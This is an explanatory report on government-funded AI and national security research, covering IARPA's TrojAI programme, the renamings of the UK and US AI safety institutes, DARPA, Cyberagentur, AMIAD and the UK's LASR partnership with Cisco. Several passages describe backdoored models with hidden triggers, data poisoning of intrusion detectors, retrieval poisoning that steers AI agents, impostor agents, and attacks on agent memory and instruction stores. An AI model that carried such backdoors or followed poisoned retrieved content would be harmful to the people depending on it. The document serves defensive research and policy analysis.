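# Government-funded research programmes on AI and national security

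## What these programmes are and what they are for

Government-funded research programmes on AI and national security pay universities, companies and state laboratories to find out how attackers can subvert AI systems, how hostile states and criminals can use AI against a country, and how AI can help defend it. For example, a defence ministry might want software to spot intruders on its networks, and the supplier might build it by taking a model that another firm had trained and training it further on public data. Somebody may have planted a backdoor at either stage, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The software could then pass traffic carrying a certain mark as harmless, yet still do well in ordinary tests, which do not contain the trigger. The ministry cannot see the original training data or tell whether anyone has tampered with the model.

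*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case, a poisoned intrusion detector, to illustrate the danger. It is the final report on TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which commissions high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. Reese and colleagues judge it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside datasets and models that go into a modern system. TrojAI's research teams therefore worked mostly on finished models, trying to find the backdoor using only the trained network.

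### Three kinds of research under one label

TrojAI is research on attacks against AI systems. Academics call this field adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against those attacks.

Research on threats from AI examines what somebody could do with an intact model, or what the model might do unprompted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, has compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A cyber defence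 agency can treat this gap as a warning time, roughly the time between a dangerous skill appearing in a model that its maker controls and the same skill becoming available to anyone with enough hardware.

In research on AI for defence and intelligence, the state uses AI as a tool. One example is software that sorts satellite images for analysts. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes another, the National Cyber Shield, which is meant to use agentic AI (systems that carry out chains of actions by themselves) to improve British cyber defences.

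One project can fall under two of these headings. The ministry's intrusion detector uses AI for defence, but the worry is that the AI itself could be attacked. TrojAI ran test rounds on models of this kind. One round used software that screens PDF files for malware, and another used software that recognises traffic between hijacked machines and whoever controls them. Work on hacking skill also has two uses. A model that is good at finding software flaws is a threat in an attacker's hands, and the Treasury's package also pays for a centre that will use AI tools to find such flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers do. Some programmes overlap deliberately. Plexal, a company that belongs to the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), describes the laboratory's mission as reducing "risks to and from AI".

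### Safety, security and the renamings of 2025

AI safety research studies how a system might cause harm that nobody intends, because it makes mistakes, treats some groups unfairly or pursues goals its makers never gave it. AI security in the strict sense is, by Plexal's definition, the practice of defending AI models, applications and the systems around them against harmful actions by adversaries. Some governments also use the term more broadly to mean protecting a country from harm done with or by AI, as in the name of the UK's AI Security Institute.

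The same weakness in a model can be both a safety flaw and a security flaw. TrojAI's researchers found that models develop weaknesses without sabotage, by learning false shortcuts from their data. For example, a model that has seen cows mostly on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. This is a safety flaw, and it becomes a security flaw when an attacker notices the shortcut and can exploit it much as if it were a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural" trojans, and report that some of the programme's methods can help find and fix safety flaws too.

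The choice between "safety" and "security" became political in 2025. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had founded the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2023 to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme, according to LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech in Munich. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

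Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping a subject from it. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the change matched what the public expects of such a body. He added that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance.

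Critics objected for different reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said in a Press Association report carried by LBC that the decision risked leaving a whole range of harms unaddressed. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation wanted less attention to risk. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI. Khlaaf, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, feared that superficial checks done in the name of security would clear frontier models for defence use before they were ready.

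*The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, offers another reading, that Britain was aligning itself with new American priorities. Both countries had just refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which fits this reading but is only circumstantial evidence. The British government gave its own reasons for not signing, including that the text lacked "practical clarity", and the American institute kept its old name for almost four more months.

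On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, but also that AI systems would stay secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory". The tasks Lutnick listed are more conventional than his rhetoric, and include evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks and searching for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, the same problem as in TrojAI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the potential of commercial AI, with some safety evaluation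 left in place, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name.

Britain's institute now has enough of a record to check how much its renaming changed. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the institute's first grant fund under the new name, which invited work on human oversight of autonomous systems. Hogarth, welcoming the fund, spoke of open questions in "technical AI safety". The institute has since published a study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people, a subject close to the misinformation in Sunak's first remit. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities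 could outrun the ability to control them, and that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. That letter suggests the institute is not a narrow security agency. The renaming took bias out of the remit, as Birtwistle said, but the institute still studies extreme risks.

### Who does what

Science ministries fund civil research and set national research policy. Much of their money reaches universities through research councils, which award grants largely on the judgement of other academics and leave researchers fairly free to choose their questions. Defence ministries fund research to meet military needs. They may run their own laboratories, such as the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), or agencies that commission outsiders, such as the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).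 Intelligence agencies publish the least of these groups, although they know the most about what hostile states are trying to do. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, works publicly mainly through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyber security. Universities contribute methods and trained researchers, and AI companies build most of the models that the other groups study.

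TrojAI shows how these roles fit together in a single programme. IARPA set the problem and funded the work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civil agency in the Commerce Department, ran the tests with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon and Sandia National Laboratories. The performers, as American agencies call the organisations they pay to do research, worked in teams that combined companies such as Peraton with universities such as Purdue and Boston, and none of them evaluated its own work.

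These duties sometimes move between ministries. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran AISI until July 2026, when Burnham's incoming government broke the department up. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) justifies this by saying that technology and innovation are not separate sectors of the economy. Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’* reports that AISI went to the Cabinet Office and the science portfolio to an enlarged business department. This moved the institute closer to the prime minister and further from the people who manage the general science budget. By October it was issuing joint announcements with the Cabinet Office and the NCSC, including the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

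### Research, purchasing and regulation

A ministry that funds research pays for an attempt to learn something, and a negative answer may be worth the money. This differs from buying equipment, where the ministry specifies a product and can refuse one that fails. The TrojAI programme, for example, ended with no dependable way to remove a backdoor from a model without leaving traces or damaging the model's performance. It would have been a failure as a purchase of backdoor removers, but the intelligence agencies learned that they could not count on cleaning a suspect model, which is useful to know before deploying one.

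Budgets mix research with operations. The HM Treasury plan for the National Cyber Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for inventors of new cyber defences, which is close to research, and preparations for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where firms can try out products. The same list includes a £70 million vulnerability centre that will deploy AI tools, so most of its work will be operations. Adding up such announcements therefore overstates what a country spends on AI security research.

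Regulation differs from both because it binds people whom the government does not pay. In October 2025 the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra was asked whether AISI would acquire binding regulatory functions. She replied that the institute does scientific research and that existing regulators should govern most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This was changing a year later, when Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. AISI's staff test models at a company's invitation, so the institute's position would change if the state could require companies to allow testing.

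### Why governments pay, and the case against

AI companies employ their own security researchers, so governments need a reason to fund this work too. One reason is that governments have secret knowledge of threats. A company can test whether its model explains a step in making a nerve agent, but it cannot easily know which step is holding a particular group back, because that information is classified. This is presumably why Kyle tied AISI so closely to the NCSC and the national security community. Outsiders have trouble judging this argument because they cannot see whether the secret knowledge has improved any test.

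Public money also pays for work that has no market yet. Research on backdoors was in its infancy when IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, according to Reese and colleagues. Few customers would have paid for a detector at the time. The programme released datasets that outside researchers went on to use, a benefit that no single firm could have charged for. AISI's grant fund tries to select for such work by giving priority to projects that would not happen without its support. The principle is sound, but applicants have a strong incentive to claim that their projects depend on the grant.

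Independence is another reason for governments to test models, because a firm that tests its own model has a commercial interest in the result. Khlaaf wants safety evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in the country's arrangements. Public ownership does not guarantee independence. The announcement that renamed AISI also promoted a new agreement between the government and Anthropic, whose models the institute helps to evaluate. A different government unit had negotiated the agreement, and nothing suggests that it affected any test, but the state was seeking a partnership with the firm while evaluating its models. CAISI is in a similar position, since Lutnick asked it both to evaluate American AI systems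 and to protect their makers from "burdensome" foreign rules.

A practical objection to these programmes is that the companies hold the models, the data and most of the skilled staff, so public researchers start late and depend on what the companies release. TrojAI's history supports this objection. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, the year the programme began work, but the teams could not start on large language models until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023, and the test round on pre-trained language models dates from April 2024. By the end, Reese and colleagues considered the older detection methods obsolete for models of that size. Newer projects rely on the companies more openly. The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab is to receive £100 million of public money and, from OpenAI and Anthropic, up to £200 million in model credits, valued at prices the companies set.

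The objection is strongest against a state that hopes to build its own frontier models or to repeat security work that companies already do for their customers. It is weaker against testing and backdoor detection, which require public researchers to have access to a model but not to own it. But a firm that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, so its examiners have a reason to avoid offending it. The agreements that Lutnick described for CAISI are voluntary, and the British MPs listed the lack of statutory powers over model access as a separate gap.

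## Choosing who runs the programme

A government that decides to pay for this research must also decide which institution should run it. Suppose the defence ministry with the suspect intrusion detector wants a better test for backdoors. University researchers could publish a method and let outsiders check it for mistakes, but they may never see the network traffic the detector handles. The ministry's own scientists can see the traffic, but may have to keep their findings secret. An agency could contract either group, provided its staff can tell good work from bad.

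Governments mostly choose among five forms: an agency that commissions research from outsiders, a centre inside the defence or intelligence services, an institute inside a civil ministry, a partnership laboratory, and an independent national institute that takes on a security mission.

### Agencies that commission outsiders

The US Department of Defense created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet Sputnik satellite. It runs no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), it had a little over 200 government employees, about 100 of them programme managers who oversaw roughly $3 billion a year. Companies did 62% of the work by value in 2020 and universities 18%. DARPA's budget has since grown to $4.322 billion for the 2026 financial year, and the president has asked Congress for $5.039 billion for 2027.

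The programme managers come from universities, companies and start-ups, and usually stay for three to five years. A manager at the National Science Foundation, which funds civil science, generally inherits a programme and relies on panels of academic reviewers to pick the projects. A DARPA manager invents the programme, which the agency's leaders must approve, and can pick projects without a review panel. DARPA is also separate from the army, navy and air force, so it can start work before any of them has written a formal requirement.

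This freedom depends on two legal powers. Since 1998 DARPA has been able to hire scientists directly for up to six years, outside the normal civil service rules and at higher pay. Since 1989 it has also been able to sign "other transactions", agreements exempt from the government's procurement regulations, which helps it work with companies that would otherwise avoid the Pentagon. A country that copied DARPA's structure without these powers would probably end up with an ordinary funding office. Even with these powers, the model has drawbacks. About a quarter of the managers leave each year, and critics cited by the Congressional Research Service complain that the agency loses track of what it has already tried and recruits new managers from the old ones' networks.

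In 2026, DARPA renamed its office for cyber research and data analysis from the Information Innovation Office to the Information Processing Techniques Office. DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026) reports that the office paused its general call for proposals during the change, and that DARPA as a whole now wants to speed up the deployment of AI as well as fund long-term research.

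IARPA applies the same model to intelligence. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, and it hands its results to those agencies rather than fielding technology itself. Slides from an earlier director's time describe a method close to DARPA's, with rotating managers and open competition, and a commitment to publishing results and data as far as possible. IARPA kept that commitment in TrojAI by making datasets public.

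The agency has since moved closer to purchasing. In April 2026 it released five AI programmes under a new "accelerator" framework, to extract information from sources such as satellite imagery and online video (IARPA, 2026). Three months later it opened a marketplace where companies and individual developers can offer finished products to the intelligence agencies (IARPA, 2026). Assessors review the offers every 30 days, and the listed topics include cyber and AI security. The marketplace may well get useful tools to analysts sooner, but it could not have replaced TrojAI in 2019, when hardly anyone had a backdoor detector to sell.

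IARPA also shows how much an agency depends on its parent, in this case ODNI. *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (Defense One, 2025) reports that ODNI had slightly under 2,000 staff when President Trump returned to office and about 1,500 by August 2025, when it announced 200 further job cuts. More cuts followed in 2026, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that neither the White House nor ODNI's leadership had given details of them, so IARPA's share is unclear.

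Germany's defence and interior ministries founded a commissioning agency, the Agentur für Innovation in der Cybersicherheit (Cyberagentur), in 2020. It is a state-owned company with 116 staff and spends €80 million a year on research programmes, according to the Austrian Interior Ministry. DARPA's managers largely choose their own problems, whereas Cyberagentur gives priority to needs it has agreed with the government bodies that will use the results. According to its *Präsentation Kurzvorstellung* (2026), the agency may hire researchers in Germany or in other EU and NATO countries. It passes their results to the federal government, and the researchers can publish unless secrecy rules prevent it.

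Cyberagentur has to follow procurement law. In its usual procedure, pre-commercial procurement, several teams work on the same problem and the agency drops the weaker ones at fixed stages. According to idw, a German science news service, the first competition of this kind offered €30 million over five years for AI that finds weaknesses in networks, detects attacks and helps identify the attacker.

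Cyberagentur's *Small inquiry* reports that by early 2026 the agency had 14 programmes running, had completed six projects and had dropped 26. The agency presents the 26 as evidence of strict selection, which is partly fair. But it had never abandoned a whole programme, and picking the best team for a question is easier than admitting that the question was bad. The agency is discussing a "Freedom Act" to cut bureaucracy, which suggests that it finds the present rules slow. Its strategy for 2026 to 2030 extends its work to more mature technology, up to prototypes that run in realistic conditions.

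### Centres inside defence and intelligence

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. In 2023 it announced an AI Security Center to bring together its existing work on AI security, as the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* reported. The centre belongs to the part of the NSA that works with companies on cyber security. Its job is to protect AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", in the words of the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page.

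That page uses the centre's new name. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), but some still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre's task appears unchanged.

An in-house centre can test defences against attacks known only from secret reports, but the public mostly sees the resulting advice. In May 2025 the NSA centre released joint guidance on securing the data that AI systems use, and in October 2026 the NSA announced that the centre had joined other agencies in advising organisations on how to prepare for AI incidents. Network managers can act on this guidance, but outside researchers cannot see the evidence behind it, so they have little chance of correcting any mistakes.

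France chose an in-house centre that builds AI systems. The Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD) is a national service attached to the minister for the armed forces, under the Ministère des Armées' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024). AMIAD's *Défense et IA 0.3* (2024) sums up the agency's mission as putting AI into production. The agency has a technical site at Bruz in Brittany and a research site at Palaiseau near Paris.

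AMIAD started quickly. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, took the job in February 2024, the agency opened in May, and it had 105 staff by the following January, according to his testimony in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025). About 50 of them were experts the ministry already employed, so a country without such people could not repeat this. AMIAD planned to reach 300 staff by 2026, with a budget that ActuIA put at €300 million.

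AMIAD is meant to keep France from depending on other powers for defence AI, but the agency still needs outside partners. It has signed a memorandum of understanding with Mistral AI, the French model developer. In February 2026 it also agreed with ENSTA, an engineering school, to set up a joint laboratory for robotics and drones, as Theatrum Belli's *Création d'un laboratoire dédié à l'IA et de la robotique* reported.

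Britain's Dstl is older and covers all of defence science. Its scientists can handle classified data, but it also contracts work out to universities and companies, so it is partly a commissioning agency.

### Civil institutes, partnerships and independent bodies

An institute inside a civil ministry employs its own researchers but is separate from the defence and intelligence agencies. One example is CAISI, within NIST, which has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since Trump's order. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities and works with the defence department and the intelligence agencies on methods. Companies may find it easier to deal with such a body than with a spy agency, and it can publish much of what it finds. It is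 also exposed to politics, as AISI's renaming and change of ministry showed.

In a partnership laboratory, government bodies supply problems and money, while universities and companies supply most of the researchers, who remain their employees. LASR works this way, with GCHQ and Dstl among the government partners and Oxford and Queen's University Belfast among the universities. The government gains access to people who would not join the civil service. In return, it has to share control, and every partner must agree on who owns the results and who may publish them.

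The last form gives an existing national institute a security mission. The Alan Turing Institute, a charity that British universities and a research council founded in 2015, already had its own staff and partners when Peter Kyle pressed it in 2025 to concentrate on defence and national security. Using an existing institute saves the government from building a new one, but the institute's researchers may have joined to work on health or the environment, and ministers can influence its board only indirectly, mainly through funding.

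| Form | Who sets the questions | Who employs the researchers | Access to secrets | Freedom to publish | Speed of hiring and spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning agency | Programme managers at DARPA; mainly government users at Cyberagentur | Companies, universities and state laboratories under contract | Good for the agency's staff, limited for most university teams, as in TrojAI | Wide in TrojAI; subject to secrecy rules at Cyberagentur | Fast at DARPA through special powers; slower at Cyberagentur under procurement law |
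| In-house centre | The ministry or service, as at AMIAD | The state, as at Dstl | Best, as at the NSA | Narrow; the NSA centre mostly issues guidance | Fast at AMIAD while it could transfer staff |
| Civil ministry institute | The ministry and the institute's leaders, as at CAISI | The state, as at AISI | Through other agencies; CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified | Wide, as with AISI's study in *Science* | Tied to the ministry's rules and reorganisations, as at AISI |
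| Partnership laboratory | Government and research partners together, as at LASR | Each partner, as at LASR | Good for LASR's government partners, limited for the rest | Wide for LASR's university work, if the partners agree | Universities can hire quickly; agreements among LASR's many partners take time |
| Independent institute | Its board, under pressure from funders, as at the Turing | The institute and its universities, as at the Turing | Only through separate projects with cleared staff | Wide, as for most of the Turing's work | Free to hire on its own terms, but slow to change direction |

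Every row of the table involves a trade-off between secrecy and openness, which a government cannot avoid by choosing a different form. Speed also depends on legal powers, which is why DARPA and Cyberagentur work at different speeds despite having the same form. A government that needs to move quickly may therefore gain more from changing its hiring and procurement rules than from creating a new body.

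### Arrangements that fit none of these neatly

France handles civil AI security through a network. In January 2025 it launched INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security that is not a separate legal entity. It links the national cyber security agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government unit that studies digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat steers it together with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. France could start without recruiting anyone or passing a law, but INESIA's researchers still answer to four employers, each with other priorities.

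In November 2024, Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute within its industry ministry, with a small budget of C$50 million over five years. The institute divides its research between two organisations. CIFAR, an independent research charity, runs a programme in which academics propose the projects, and the National Research Council, a state body, carries out projects that the government directs. This lets scientists pursue their own ideas while still allowing officials to commission research on the problems they face.

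The European Union funds civil and defence research through separate programmes. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe, must focus exclusively on civil applications. The European Defence Fund, with about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, pays for defence research and development, normally by groups of at least three organisations from three countries. A team with a new backdoor detector could seek civil money to protect hospitals or defence money to protect drones, and would face different rules for largely the same mathematics. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed opening the next research programme, due to start in 2028, to technology with both civil and military uses.

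NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) supports companies rather than research groups. It announces challenges of interest to the allies, chooses start-ups whose products could serve both civil and military customers, and gives them access to test centres and small grants. The first grant has typically been €100,000, which can help a firm adapt a product to military needs but would not pay for years of work on an unsolved problem.

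China tries to remove the boundary between civil and military research. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, which a commission chaired by Xi Jinping has overseen since 2017, universities and private companies are supposed to share technology and people with the armed forces. Several leading engineering universities have long worked for the defence industry.

There is little public information on how military-civil fusion works in practice. China's published defence budget gives no figure for AI research, and officials have used the term less in public since it drew American sanctions. Foreign analysts rely heavily on procurement notices and scientific papers, which show what the army buys openly and who writes papers with whom, but not who chooses the secret projects or whether companies cooperate willingly. China's entries in the table would therefore be guesses. The policy's existence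 shows what China hopes to achieve but not whether the policy works, which matters to any country considering copying it.

### A worked choice: £10 million a year

A mid-sized NATO member might have £10 million a year for its programme, a few good computer science departments and perhaps twenty AI researchers with security clearances. It wants to know whether it can trust the AI systems that its army and power companies are buying.

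A small version of DARPA would probably be the wrong choice. In 2021 DARPA spent about $30 million for each programme manager. This country's budget for the programme is less than half of that, so one or two people's tastes would determine all the funding decisions. German-style competitions are also expensive. Cyberagentur's €30 million contest cost an average of €6 million a year, about half the money available here, and covered only one broad problem.

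An in-house centre would have to take most of its cleared researchers from the national cyber security agency, which needs them to deal with attacks. AMIAD was able to start with about 50 experts from within the ministry, but this country has no such reserve. A testing institute in a civil ministry would largely repeat the work of AISI and CAISI, and AI companies have less reason to give a small customer early access to their models.

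The partnership laboratory suits it best. One university would host the laboratory and employ most of the researchers, who would need no clearance. Five or six cleared specialists in the cyber security agency would set the problems. They would tell the university what kind of model the army uses and how much of it a defender can inspect, but would not hand over traffic from the army's network, so the researchers would build a substitute from public data. When a method worked on the substitute, the specialists would try it on the real system and report back as much as they could. The few cleared specialists would spend their time on the two steps that need secrets, and the university could publish the rest.

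Perhaps £7 million could go to the university teams, £1 million to the cleared group, and the remainder to computing and a yearly open call. Part of the university money should fund projects that the academics propose themselves, as in Canada, because officials will not think of everything. The arrangement is most likely to fail if the agency pulls its specialists away whenever there is a serious attack. The academics would then start choosing questions because they make good papers. To prevent this, the government could give the cleared group its own budget and require the group's consent before any project is renewed.

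Different facts would justify a different choice. If most of the important questions concerned weapons or intelligence data with no public substitute, the country would need an in-house centre, even a tiny one, and should spend its first years getting security clearances for staff. It could afford competing teams and a commissioning agency if its budget were nearer to Cyberagentur's €80 million. If its universities were weak in the field, it could follow Cyberagentur in hiring researchers from allied countries, though it would train few of its own. If it already had a strong national institute whose staff wanted the work, a contract with that institute would be quicker than founding a laboratory.

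## A partnership laboratory in practice: the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is Britain's main experiment with the partnership model. Pat McFadden, then the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, launched it on 25 November 2024 at the NATO Cyber Defence Conference in London. It started with £8.22 million from the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for security work across government. In *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech*, McFadden spoke of a "new AI arms race" and gave the example of North Korea, which the United States had accused of using AI to speed up its malware development.

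Oxford has a leading role in LASR, but the laboratory is a partnership across several sites, so McFadden was only partly right to place it "at the University of Oxford". The Alan Turing Institute has its own team, Queen's University Belfast contributes a cyber security centre in Northern Ireland, and Plexal runs a shared workspace called the LASR Hub in Stratford, east London.

Doughty (2024), then a minister at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), told Parliament in *Laboratory for AI Security Research* that the FCDO leads the programme. He said that departments had developed the idea jointly and had designed its governance so that the results would inform all of them. The foreign secretary is also responsible for GCHQ, which helps explain why a foreign ministry leads research on software flaws. According to Markson (2024), in *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security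 Research*, LASR planned from the start to work with like-minded countries, beginning with NATO allies and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

### What each partner does

The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* lists the five departments that take part: computer science, engineering science, mathematics, physics and statistics. They support a first group of ten doctoral students, who work on the security of AI and machine learning under David De Roure, the university's academic director for LASR. A doctorate in England usually takes three or four years, so most of their theses will probably not appear before 2028. Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), which studies how well countries can protect themselves, examines the risks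 in AI supply chains, meaning the outside models, data and software an organisation uses to build its own system.

The partnership also needs administrators. In December 2025 the University of Oxford advertised for someone to handle LASR's governance, reporting, finances and contracts, at a salary of £49,119 to £58,265 (*LASR Operations Manager*, 2025). This is an ordinary expense for a partnership, since each partner has its own lawyers and accounts.

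The Turing Institute employs researchers directly and also funds work elsewhere, including through a 2024 call to universities. The research covers weaknesses in AI models, ways to detect tampering with them, and safeguards against malicious use. *Cyber is a poster child for growth* (McFadden, 2025) reports that by May 2025 LASR had funded nine researchers at the Turing and projects at eight universities besides Oxford, including Queen's and Lancaster.

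Queen's takes part through its Centre for Secure Information Technologies. Plexal's *LASR work commences* describes two of the centre's projects. In one, the Belfast researchers are trying to make AI malware detectors catch malicious programs that have been altered to look harmless. Attackers can often make such changes without stopping the program from doing its damage. In the other, the researchers apply formal verification to groups of AI models on autonomous vehicles. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system always obeys a stated rule.

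The Belfast centre's contribution to LASR builds on its existing Cyber-AI Hub. The hub also has its own programme, which includes bursaries and a yearly survey of Northern Ireland's cyber security industry. These are not LASR achievements, and the government's *Evaluation of the Cyber AI Hub* covers the programme separately.

Plexal, an innovation company, works with industry by organising events, finding out what security problems companies have with AI, and running short programmes for small firms. GCHQ and the NCSC bring knowledge of real attacks, and McFadden said LASR's first corporate partner would work with them. Dstl links the partnership to the armed forces, although the launch announcements included no particular task for it.

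The published lists of partners differ, mainly in how they list the government partners. Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research* reproduced the fullest list, which comes from the launch press release. In early 2025, LASR's *Open Call for Sponsorship* gave a much shorter one.

| List | Universities and Plexal | Government members named |
|---|---|---|
| Government Technology, from the launch press release | Oxford, Turing, Queen's, Plexal | FCDO, DSIT, GCHQ, NCSC, Dstl, AISI |
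| University of Oxford, after the launch | Oxford, Turing, Queen's, Plexal | FCDO, DSIT, GCHQ, NCSC |
| LASR, call for sponsors, early 2025 | Oxford, Turing, Queen's, Plexal | AISI |
| Plexal, page for industry | Oxford, Turing, Queen's, Plexal | FCDO, DSIT, "intelligence agencies" |

Oxford, the Turing, Queen's and Plexal appear in every list, and they are the partners that carry out the public work. Some of the lists say only that the partners "include" certain bodies, so a government body's absence from a list does not show that it left. The position of the AI Security Institute (AISI) is the least clear. The launch press release lists it as a member, but AISI itself describes LASR as an outside body it has partnered with, like the NCSC and Dstl. This suggests that AISI cooperates with LASR but does not help to run it.

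### The 2025 round with Cisco

Plexal had already run one programme, LASR Validate, when the American network equipment and security software maker Cisco joined. The programme brought six small firms together for six weeks in early 2025 to learn about security problems in sectors such as finance, telecoms and defence, and to propose a proof of concept. Plexal's *LASR Validate begins* shows how broadly the organisers interpreted AI security. One firm, Fendr, was building tools to stop staff leaking sensitive code into language models, which fits the subject well. Another, Pytilia, was working on reducing the false alarms that AI models send to human analysts, which is closer to making AI useful than to defending it from attack.

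McFadden announced the Cisco partnership in May 2025 at CyberUK, the government's cyber security conference. Plexal and Cisco then invited small British firms to apply for a ten-week programme on agentic AI. Cisco's *Building Trustworthy AI* (2025) gave the deadline as 9 July. LASR's website gives 15 September, which must be a mistake or refer to something else, because Plexal planned to run the programme from late August to the end of October.

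LASR (2025) set out the programme's three topics. One was how AI agents can find and verify each other on a network. For example, if a power company uses an AI agent to order spare parts, that agent has to find the supplier's agent and make sure it is genuine, because an attacker could register an impostor under a similar name. The organisers wanted agents to have an equivalent of DNS and HTTPS, the systems that direct a browser to the right website and encrypt the connection. They said the topic drew on Cisco's own "Internet of Agents" initiative, so the sponsor had a direct interest in at least one of the topics.

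The next topic was the information an agent uses. The power company's agent may look up manuals and contracts before it acts, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who adds a false manual to the collection can steer the agent without altering the model. The agent may also fetch a confidential contract for an employee who is not allowed to see it. Firms could propose ways to check what the agent retrieves and who may see it, or use confidential computing, which processes data in a part of the hardware that outsiders cannot read.

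The last topic was the platform that agents run on. An attacker might bypass the power company's agent and break into its memory store or the system that updates its instructions. One defence is to give each component only the permissions it needs. The ordering agent could then buy a transformer but not change its own spending limit.

Successful firms were to receive funding, mentoring and access to tools. Cisco also listed desks at the LASR Hub and a secure testbed where the firms could try their products. Over the ten weeks, they were to build a new security product, check that it met a real need and test it.

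Little is known about the round's results. In its own account, LASR names no participating firms and gives no grant sizes or test results. It says only that the programme allowed firms to test their assumptions and strengthen their proposals. When Plexal opened a second call with Cisco in December 2025, its chief commercial officer, Saj Huq, said that the earlier round had found "a group of novel companies". The sponsor was evidently satisfied enough to continue. But an outsider cannot tell whether anyone bought any of the products, or whether any of them stopped an attack that existing software would have missed.

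### Supply chains, agents and infrastructure

The second Cisco call covered AI supply chains, and applications closed on 5 January 2026. It offered eight weeks of support on three problems: running and monitoring AI safely on equipment at sites such as power stations, finding out where the parts of an AI system came from, and making sure nobody tampers with a model during its working life.

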